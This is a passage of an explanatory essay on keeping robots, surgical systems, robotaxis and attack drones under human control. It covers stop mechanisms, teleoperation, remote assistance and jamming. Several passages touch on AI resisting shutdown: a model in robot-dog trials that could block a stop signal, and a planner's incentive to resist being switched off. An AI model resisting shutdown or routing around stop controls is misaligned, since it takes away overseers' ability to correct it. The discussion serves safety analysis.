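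These drawbacks are smallest where the job is narrow. Infobae describes a pilot in which Apollo 2 robots running version 2.5 worked on active production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. They took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them on trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success. A robot with only this job loses little if engineers fence it in and give it a short list of skills. According to UA.News, Parada said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks. Households want that range, so they would notice the restrictions much more.

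Every limit of this kind applies to a quantity that a sensor can measure, such as distance, speed or force, so none of them can establish that the robot is doing the right job. If the planner looks up the weather in London, Ontario, instead of London, England, the robot may pack snow boots without exceeding any limit. A useful list of kitchen skills would also have let the robot throw away the flowers, because it would include picking things up and putting them in the bin. Only a person, or a model that understands what the person wanted, can catch mistakes like these.

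### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power is the usual fallback when other limits fail. It works well for an arm bolted to the floor, whose brakes can lock the joints as soon as the current stops. But a two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright. Without it, a robot leaning one degree would topple in about a second, or sooner if its knees gave way.

If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops by 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 410 joules. That is more than 300 times the energy the speed rule allows the robot to carry towards a person 0.7 metres away. A robot 1.7 metres tall can also hit someone 1.7 metres away as it falls, so a half-metre margin would not protect them.

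Engineers propose a controlled stop, in which the robot halts, lowers itself into a squat or onto its knees, and only then loses power. They can also keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, suspend it from an overhead frame during tests, or program it to fall away from people if it can't regain its balance. For work close to people, it may be better to put the arms on a wide, wheeled base, which stays upright without power but can't climb stairs.

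A controlled stop relies on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. A separate timer can guard against this by cutting the power after, say, three seconds, whether or not the robot is down. But a faulty robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel three metres in that time, so a shorter delay may be safer in a small room. The stop signal should also go straight to the balance controller, bypassing the planner, so that a model like the one in Palisade's robot dog trials cannot block it.

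The automatic stop in Gemini Robotics ER 2 goes through the planner, which calls a safety function when someone gets too close. Hansen and Xu report that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume work automatically once the area was clear. This is convenient when someone is only walking past, but an owner who walks up to stop the robot from packing a suitcase, then leaves the room, could come back to find the suitcase full. The robot also needs a stop that lasts until a person releases it.

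## Robots driven by a remote person, in surgery and in the home

Gemini Robotics needs its caps, zones and lists because a model chooses the robot's movements. Teleoperation, in which a person chooses them, is the strictest form of tool use that still gets physical work done. Surgeons have used it for more than two decades, and at least one maker of household humanoids now uses it for chores its robot can't manage alone.

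### How a da Vinci system works

The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive, is a system for keyhole surgery, in which surgeons operate through small cuts. The surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, looks at a 3D picture from a camera inside the body and moves two hand controllers. The older model that Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, used for research has three arms for instruments and a fourth for the camera. The instruments copy the surgeon's hands at a smaller scale:

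- movement of the instrument's tip = s × movement of the hand

If s is one third, moving the hand three centimetres moves the tip one centimetre, and a slip of the hand shrinks in the same proportion. A pedal called the clutch disconnects the hands from the instruments, so the surgeon can return to a comfortable position without moving anything inside the patient. The instruments lock if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer.

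In robotic surgery, the surgeon makes the equivalent of the first three of the four decisions involved in clearing a table. Software makes only the last, working out how far to turn each motor so that the instrument's tip follows the surgeon's hand. No part of the system stores the goal "remove the gallbladder", so the machine can't drift from it. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, puts most commercial surgical robots at Level 0, meaning no autonomy.

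Hospitals have widely accepted this arrangement. Intuitive (2026) counted 12,094 installed da Vinci systems at the end of September 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Surgeons used them for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly 290 operations per system, or a little more than one per working day.

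### Why the surgeon still makes every movement

Regulation is part of the explanation. The maker of a teleoperated arm has to show that the arm follows the surgeon's hand accurately and fails safely. The maker of an arm that moves by itself would also have to show that the arm makes good decisions in patients whose anatomy varies. It would take about 3,000 operations without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one operation in a thousand.

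Liability is another reason to keep the surgeon in control. When a surgeon makes every movement, a harmed patient knows whom to hold responsible, unless the machine failed. If a program made the cut, the surgeon, the hospital and the maker could blame one another. A surgeon who was still responsible for the program's movements would want to watch each one closely, and so would save little time.

The third reason is that automating part of an operation saves a surgeon's time only if the surgeon can spend it elsewhere, and somebody has to be ready to take over if the patient bleeds. The value of that time ought otherwise to favour automation. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. The third reason is probably the most important, because regulators and insurers would have more cause to adapt if automation freed many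 surgeons.

The restriction is also less of a drawback for hospitals than it might seem, because they buy a da Vinci to help surgeons work more precisely through small cuts, not to save labour. Intuitive has little reason to lift the restriction, since it earns money from every operation regardless of who moves the arms. Instruments and accessories brought in $1.80 billion, or a little under $2,000 per procedure, of its $3.05 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the newest da Vinci has European clearance for force feedback, which gives surgeons a sense of touch and leaves them in control.

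### One stage of an operation without a person steering

Research systems have gone further. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025), a da Vinci research system carried out one stage of a gallbladder removal by itself. The robot grasped the gallbladder, put three clips on each of two tubes (usually a duct and an artery) and cut both tubes, returning to a starting position after each clip and cut. Counting these returns, the stage had 17 tasks, and the robot completed them all on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data.

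The design resembles Shi and colleagues' household robot, in which a planner gives a control policy its tasks in words. In this design, the planner also writes a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and sets a flag to true when something has gone wrong. The policy receives the correction if the flag is true and the ordinary task otherwise.

Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* show the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once or overshooting, and the grasper missing the gallbladder. Each time, the planner issued a correction and the robot recovered. Kim and colleagues had prepared for such mistakes by putting the robot in bad positions and recording how a person got it out of them.

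Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in three. Errors also accumulate over a long procedure. A robot that succeeded at each task 99% of the time would complete all 17 only 84% of the time. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even a 1% failure rate for the whole stage would affect about 7,000 people a year.

The conditions were much easier than in a patient. The organs lay outside the body, without breathing or blood flow, although the robot coped when the team simulated blood with red dye. For the training recordings, people first separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue, which takes a good deal of judgment, and a third arm held the organ still. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because the artery branched or crossed the duct, but a surgeon can't exclude patients for this reason.

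People set the robot's goal of clipping and cutting the tubes, divided the work into 17 tasks and fixed their order. The planner determined when each task had ended and whether to correct the movement, so "autonomous" in the paper's title refers to how the robot achieved that goal. A person can also correct the robot by speaking to it. SRT-H goes well beyond teleoperation, but it is still a narrow tool.

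### Live rabbits and the choice of when to cut

Yee and colleagues have since tested a different learned policy on living animals. They attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. They then trained a policy to remove an appendix with two robot arms. The policy completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. In the fourth, a safety program stopped an arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

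The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to start each phase (approach, lift, approach for the cut, cut). A program meant to recognise the phases from video matched the surgeon's choice of phase only 24.6% of the time in the live animals. In earlier tests on dead rabbits, it had typically jumped ahead to the cut within about ten seconds. So the policy moved the instruments well enough, but a person had to decide what it should be doing. The cutting current also flowed only if five checks were met, including a switch the operator controlled.

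The policy controlled the arms for 15 to 34 seconds per animal while the surgeon watched. That is an impressive demonstration, but it saves the surgeon almost no time. The policy may reduce the risk of injury, since an instrument that pushes sideways can tear the opening it passes through. The arms would have stopped if the sideways error had reached five millimetres. Under the policy, the error never exceeded 0.84 millimetres, and every reading over the five-millimetre limit that day came while a person was driving.

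### NEO and the operator on call

Teleoperation doesn't require a machine built for one job. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals on live pigs in which surgeons remotely controlled humanoid robots. The surgeons did the clipping by hand because no suitable clip applier existed for the robots. In a home, a single humanoid can attempt laundry, dishes and tidying.

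NEO, a soft-bodied, 30-kilogram humanoid from the American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. 1X opened orders in October 2025. Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the first American homes would receive the robot at the end of 2026. By October 2026 it was on sale but still relied on an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). It is unclear how many households have one. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027.

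An AI model called Redwood controls 1X's NEO robot during basic chores. For anything harder, the owner can book a session in 1X's Expert Mode, which Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes. The owner gives the operator, a 1X employee in the United States, access by voice or phone. The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and controls its body with a headset, while rings of light at the robot's ears change colour to show that a person is in control. Owners can also drive the robot themselves with a headset.

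SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts that a person controlled NEO during every task when the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with it in October 2025. Smartmania reports that in an early press test the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. A person was controlling it then too, so the body and the controls were slow and clumsy even without AI mistakes. SlashGear also mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera, apparently when its operator disconnected.

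The loss of privacy is the drawback that worries most people. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* points out that the operator can see and hear the home. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. But blurring people doesn't hide the letters on the table, and the robot can't clean a room it may not enter. Defenders answer that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes, but those workers don't see the home through a camera that a hacker might also get into.

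In Expert Mode, the owner sets the goal and the operator chooses how to achieve it. But the operator has goals too, such as finishing early or reading the owner's letters. So although every goal in teleoperation comes from a person, that person may not be the owner. This is less of a problem with the da Vinci, because the surgeon who controls it is the person the patient trusted to operate, and colleagues are in the room.

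### What the operator costs

A household with a teleoperated robot has to pay someone to do its chores remotely. Suppose an operator costs $30 an hour, including equipment and supervision. The robot's own price comes to about $9 per hour of work if it works two hours a day for the three years of its warranty.

- one operator per robot: $9 + $30 = $39 an hour
- one operator for ten robots: $9 + $3 = $12 an hour

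At $39, the household might be better off hiring a cleaner. 1X also couldn't offer constant teleoperation at its present subscription price. Even if the robot cost nothing, $499 a month would pay for less than 17 hours of an operator's time, or about half an hour a day.

The $12 figure assumes that no robot ever waits. With ten robots, an operator has six minutes an hour for each. If a request takes three minutes on average, including the time to look around the room, each robot could in theory ask for help twice an hour. But requests come at random, so some robots have to wait while the operator helps another. Standard queueing formulas give the waiting time, and the cost follows from the number of robots still at work, either by themselves or with the operator driving:

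- cost per hour of work = (10 × $9 + $30) ÷ robots at work

| Requests per robot for each hour it works unaided | Average wait | Robots waiting, out of ten | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 0.3 | $12 |
| 2 | 5 minutes | 1.4 | $14 |
| 4 | 13 minutes | 4.1 | $20 |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 7.0 | $40 |

At about ten requests for help an hour, a robot is no cheaper to run than one with its own operator. The limit is lower if the robot has to compete with a cleaner who charges $35 an hour. If it works half as fast as the cleaner, an hour of its work is worth $17.50, and it can request help only about three times an hour before it costs more than the cleaner. If it works a quarter as fast, an hour of its work is worth less than $9, and it costs more than the cleaner even if it never requests help.

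NEO was far from these limits when BGR wrote that it probably couldn't handle a task longer than 30 seconds on its own. If it needed three minutes of help after every 30 seconds of work, one operator could handle little more than one robot. Delay would matter more for some chores than others. Laundry can wait 13 minutes in the basket, but a robot holding hot soup would need to be able to put it down before waiting for help. Driverless car companies also use remote helpers, who have less time to respond when a car is in traffic.

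Sharing one surgeon among ten patients is much harder. By the same calculation, the average wait is two minutes even at one request an hour, which is far too long for a patient with a cut artery. A surgical policy would have to stop the bleeding itself, or need help so rarely that one free surgeon nearby could cover several operating rooms.

### Operators who train their replacements

Teleoperation produces the data a control policy needs, because it pairs camera images with the operator's next hand movements. SRT-H learned from about 18,000 demonstrations, totalling roughly 20 hours, on 34 pig gallbladders. A surgical resident trained the two people who operated the robot, who were research assistants rather than surgeons.

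Yee and colleagues note that a da Vinci records the surgeon's movements as a by-product. Intuitive's customers perform over 10,000 procedures a day, including those with a second robot for the lungs. If 1% of one day's procedures each produced an hour of usable recordings, the total would be five times what SRT-H learned from. Some recordings from patients are already public. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) analyses a release that includes surgeons' hand movements from 99 human gallbladder removals with Versius, another teleoperated system. *SurgVIL* (2026) describes an attempt to use ordinary surgical videos as well, although Yee and colleagues say that estimates of instrument positions from such videos can be off by 6 to 12 millimetres.

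1X uses recordings from every Expert Mode session to help train the model that NEO runs on. Recordings from homes are particularly useful because each home has different objects in different places. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, describes a sort of social contract in which people who buy a NEO in 2026 supply data from their homes in return for a robot that improves. BGR reports that 1X sees teleoperation as a temporary step toward full autonomy.

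Using remote operators therefore tends to make them unnecessary. Recordings of how operators handled requests reduce the number of later requests, so each operator can cover more robots and the company saves money at every step. Gwern's argument that people will replace the slow human part of a system applies especially strongly here, because the operators supply the data for their own replacement.

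A robot that copies people closely may still work unsafely. When Yee and colleagues compared versions of their policy in a simulator, the versions whose predictions best matched the recorded movements tended to be more dangerous. As they let training change more of the network that processes images, the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of trials in which an instrument strained too hard against its opening rose from 6% to 69%. A company that judged its robots only by how well they imitated its operators could dismiss the operators before the robots were safe.

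A policy that imitates operators can also learn their aims. Suppose 1X paid its operators by the session, and some of them cleared the floor quickly by pushing toys into the nearest cupboard. A policy trained on their recordings might do the same, and there would be no operator for the owner to report.

A home robot can remain a tool after teleoperation ends. A NEO that folds laundry by itself controls its own movements and perhaps plans the task, but its owner can still choose the chore and cancel it. However, there is no longer an operator who could see that something was wrong and stop. Owners who want to keep a person at the controls can book sessions for as long as 1X offers them. They can also refuse to share data, since the company says the robot works without it, but other households' recordings would still train the next version of the software.

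## Driverless cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already operates without the human operator that 1X still needs. Its cars carry paying passengers around American cities with nobody driving them, either at the wheel or remotely. The passenger enters an address, and the car's software chooses the route, the lane, when to pull out and how far to turn the wheels. Passengers have so little to do that some fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on the way home from a birthday party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right.

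Sleeping is much more dangerous in a car that the driver is supposed to supervise. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through the cones and flares around a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was on.

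### Where the duty to watch ends

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road and step in without being asked |
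| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, and stops safely if it fails | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

At Level 3, the person does not have to watch the road but must be available to take over, a duty that ends at Level 4. Level 3 is awkward because the person may read a book but has to return their attention to the road quickly. If that takes ten seconds, a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres.

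Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, despite its name. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4. The levels don't specify who chooses the destination, so even a Level 5 car could be a tool.

### Why people stop watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the trouble with having people supervise machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and power stations. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events. They also lose skills they don't use, and the emergencies left to them tend to need more skill than the routine work did.

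Bainbridge drew on wartime research by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the rare double steps. People missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. A driver has more to look at than a pointer, but can also be distracted by a phone.

A better machine can therefore make the supervisor worse. In simplified form:

- crashes per mile = times per mile the car needs rescuing × share of rescues the driver misses

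Making a supervised car more reliable does not necessarily make it safer by the same amount, because its driver may pay less attention. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 1,000 miles, and the driver fails to do so one time in 100. That makes one crash every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has to step in only about once in ten months. If that driver now fails one time in ten, the crash rate is unchanged. These numbers are hypothetical, and the driver's attention may not decline as fast as the car improves.

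Crash records are consistent with this account but don't prove it. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed a school board member, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases found in federal filings. In each case, a driver was supposed to be supervising. The public versions of these records are redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the driver was looking at the road or had time to act.

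Since March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects when glare or dust obscures its cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver properly. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. A warning helps only if the driver can refocus in time.

### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo publishes crash rates for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area through June 2026.

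| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of people driving passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. It takes the human rate from police reports and adjusts it for the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to the police. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries, where its advantage is largest.

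Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can check them. An earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a scientific journal and covered 56.7 million miles. Serious crashes are few, about three where human drivers would have had about 58, so chance could account for some of the gap, but hardly most of it. Even if the true number were nine, the reduction would be about 84%.

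The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an average driver would have had about three over this distance, too few for a precise comparison. The cars also keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not hold elsewhere (Quartz, 2026).

A similar comparison for Tesla's supervised system would not measure the system alone, because its record depends on how often drivers intervene. Tesla also runs an estimated 1,000 robotaxis, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Some of them are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercabs have hardly any record yet, because their first commercial use was on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

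### The car asks, a person answers

When a Waymo car is unsure what it is looking at, it can ask a person, which the company compared to phoning a friend in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published their replies, and Waymo's describes the following steps:

1. The car comes across something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently go on.
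2. Software passes the question to a free agent who is certified for that type of request.
3. The car stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases resolves the question before the agent answers.
4. Otherwise, the agent answers or suggests a path around the obstacle.
5. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensors and can refuse it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
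6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a question from another car.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Roughly half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan. A signal typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds to or from the Philippines. The whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, took "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 25 miles an hour covers about 56 metres in five seconds, so the car has to avoid collisions itself.

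Tesla's remote staff can drive a robotaxi themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often people help their cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses later data from California's regulator to count 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 in which remote staff helped a Waymo car, or about four per 100 rides and one every 200 miles. The cars probably generate more questions than that, since they settle most of them without help.

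### The wrong answer about a school bus

Waymo says that its remote agents only give advice and the car always does the driving. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that the agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't steer. A case from Austin, Texas, supports him. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

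The agent had only answered a question of fact, but the answer determined what the car did. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject an answer to a question it asked because its sensors had left it unsure. The agent was in Michigan and the bus was still displaying its stop arms when the car passed, so neither of the causes Markey's office wonders about, an agent without an American licence or a slow connection, seems likely. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally that morning, so a person in the car might have done no better.

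Remote help has other limits. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a shooting in March, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way. That wouldn't be possible in a car without a steering wheel. Many cars may also need help at the same time, for example when a power cut puts out the traffic lights. If 700 cars asked 70 agents for help at once and each answer took half a minute, the last car would wait five minutes and might block a fire engine during that time.

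### The price of removing the driver

A driver who has to watch the road costs a taxi company as much as one who drives, so supervised automation saves it almost nothing in wages. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for a household robot's operator, the cost per hour of running one car would be:

- a driver in every car: $30
- one remote operator for three cars: $10
- 70 agents for 3,000 cars: 70 cents

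China long required something close to the three-car ratio but has since relaxed the rule, according to a passage quoted in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Waymo also pays for sensors, mechanics and cleaners, but it saves enough on wages to explain why it wants to grow so fast. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that it wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. By Hubbard's count, it gave about 1.53 million rides in California alone in September.

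In return, Waymo must accept much closer regulation than a human driver does. To use a new vehicle or enter new territory in California, it needs approval from the state's motor vehicle department. Waymo's filing shows that it must also submit a new passenger safety plan to a second regulator. It must report minor crashes that most motorists would settle between themselves. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 cars to correct their behaviour around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had updated the software in November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do. The car in Austin passed the school bus the month after the recall.

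In July 2026, NHTSA gave robotaxi companies until the end of the month to stop blocking emergency crews, according to WRKO-AM 680's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Waymo has spent time and money on regulators' demands, but the reason to operate without drivers remains. The demands also make use of an advantage cars have over people, since one software update can correct the whole fleet, though a faulty update can spread just as widely.

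### Why no car is known to have its own goal

These cars receive goals from the company that runs them as well as an address from the passenger. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard's figures. For some of those miles, the cars were driving to their next passenger. For others, they had no ride assigned and presumably went where Waymo's dispatching software sent them. Waymo chose the purpose of these trips, so these goals were also assigned.

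No driverless car is publicly known to have pursued a goal that nobody assigned. The school bus incident was a factual mistake. The car stopped and asked, whereas a car with the goal of getting past buses would have looked for a way round. The petition about Tesla's robotaxis is less clear. It alleges that they speed in school zones, and a network trained on human driving could learn to drive as fast as people do instead of keeping to the limit. That would resemble the kitchen robot's preference for bare tables. But the petition relies on three videos, and by October NHTSA had not decided whether to investigate.

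Several features of these cars probably help restrict them to tool use. Their task is narrow, and the software that moves the car can choose only paths and speeds. It can't lock the depot gate or write to an engineer, so it has few ways to pursue anything else. The limited area helps engineers test the car on the streets where it will work, so they are more likely to discover a wrongly learned goal, although this doesn't stop the car from learning one.

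Short planning horizons remove most of the incentive to resist being switched off. Software of this kind typically plans the car's path five to ten seconds ahead. Suppose a 20-minute trip is worth 100 points, earned evenly along the way:

- value of the next 8 seconds = 100 × 8 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 0.7 points

A planner that looked only eight seconds ahead would lose less than a point even if someone were certain to switch the car off at once. By the rule from the robot dog example, it would gain from resisting only if resisting reduced its score by less than that. Route planners and dispatching software look further ahead, but they deal with little besides roads, cars and ride requests.

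The cars also do little general reasoning. To avoid being taken out of service, a car would have to represent that its owner can withdraw it, what might lead the owner to do so, and how to prevent it, none of which it needs for driving to the airport.

Of these protections, language models weaken the last one first, because they are trained on a great deal of text about recalls and about machines that people switch off. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental model based on Google's Gemini that turns camera images into a planned path and can explain its reasons in words. EMMA still planned only seconds ahead, so using a language model doesn't by itself make a car plan further ahead. Passengers' requests might. Someone could tell a future car to collect their mother, wait outside the clinic and bring her home whenever she is ready. That task could take all afternoon, and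 the car would have to stay charged and avoid being towed to finish it.

The limit on area should survive best, because a separate program can enforce it, as with a robot arm's permitted zones. Carmakers could also keep the short-horizon planner in charge of movement and use the language model only to interpret requests and answer the planner's questions, as remote agents do now. This would be safer than letting the model steer, but the model would still have considerable influence. A remote agent in Michigan sent a car past a school bus with one word, and a model with some reason to keep the trip going could do the same.

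## Military drones when the radio link is jammed

A Waymo car that loses contact with its remote agents can keep driving or pull over. Most attack drones can do neither, and the enemy is trying to jam their radio link.

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video until it hits its target. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one such strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. People make nearly every decision, much as a surgeon does with a da Vinci surgical robot, but the pilot's commands have to reach the drone by radio. When jamming blocks that signal with radio noise, most drones crash or drift off course.

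### The last thousand metres

A drone often loses its radio link just before it reaches its target, because jammers tend to be close to whatever they protect and a drone flying low can also lose its signal behind a hill. Trench Art quotes Jajcay, a volunteer who joined a Ukrainian drone team excited by the technology and left "a bit disillusioned", partly because the drones were so easy to jam. In the months after he left, software that could finish the flight without the link spread widely.

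The pilot still flies most of the way and picks the target on the video. If the signal then fails, a program on the drone recognises the target in the camera image and keeps steering towards it. The program covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 4 to 36 seconds. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that without the software, his team could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

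In the best-known estimate, reported by Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The figures are rough. Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government, and results at the front vary with the pilot, the weather and the strength of the jamming. The same report also describes the improvement as "three- or four-fold", but the percentages imply an increase of between 3.5 and 8 times, which would be a very large military advantage even at the low end.

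In exchange, the pilot gives up the ability to call off the attack. A person can walk about 50 metres in 36 seconds, so a civilian could reach a parked truck after the pilot has lost contact with the drone. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, but unlike a shell, the drone's program has to keep recognising its target and could switch to a similar truck nearby.

When a drone is jammed, it keeps its assigned goal and people can no longer withdraw that goal, even though the machine does not resist them. By Ferreira's standard of a revocable mandate, the drone becomes autonomous when the enemy starts jamming. That seems too strict for a drone flying for a few seconds towards a target that a person has just picked, but it would be fair for one that lost contact and kept searching for targets all afternoon.

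### A cable instead of a radio

An army can also replace the radio link with a fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) explains that the fibre connects the drone directly to the operator's controls. With no radio signal to jam, the pilot has a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second, so it remains a tool throughout.

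Fibre-optic control has its own drawbacks. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, notes that a longer cable means a heavier spool and a smaller warhead, and that these drones are slower and harder to fly than ordinary ones. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that the fibre tangles in undergrowth, that a passing car or animal can break it, and that a bundle of fibres can help the enemy find the operator. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that cables now reach up to 50 kilometres, and also covers Hezbollah's adoption of the drones.

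Despite these drawbacks, the drones that kept a person in control gave Russia an advantage. According to the Atlantic Council, they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Ukraine's commander-in-chief later conceded that Russia was ahead in both the number of these drones and the range of their uses. Russia can buy ready-wound spools from China, while Ukraine had to learn to wind its own.

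But both armies chose the cable because it worked, not to keep a human responsible. It doesn't reduce the number of people needed for each strike, which is a separate reason to hand more decisions to the drones, similar to the commercial pressure to remove operators from household robots and taxis. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in the Russian arms industry has claimed that new software lets one operator control several FPV drones at once.

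### Target, approval and steering

"Autonomous drone" can mean several things, depending on which decisions the software makes.

| Decision | Radio or cable drone | Drone that finishes the flight alone | Fully autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Person | Person, sometimes from the software's suggestions | Software |
| Approving the attack | Person | Person, before the link fails | Nobody approves the particular target |
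| Steering | Person | Software, at the end | Software |

Russia and Ukraine let some drones steer themselves for the last part of the flight, but people still mostly choose the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found in June 2025 that these drones still needed an operator to identify the target. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that "killer robots" were not in use in Ukraine, at least not yet.

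The evidence for 2026 is less clear. *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote, states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself and that Russia's V2U has come closest. A few pages later it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements can't both be true in the same sense. Perhaps the V2U can choose targets but seldom does so successfully. An outsider who finds the wreckage may not be able to tell whether a person chose what it hit.

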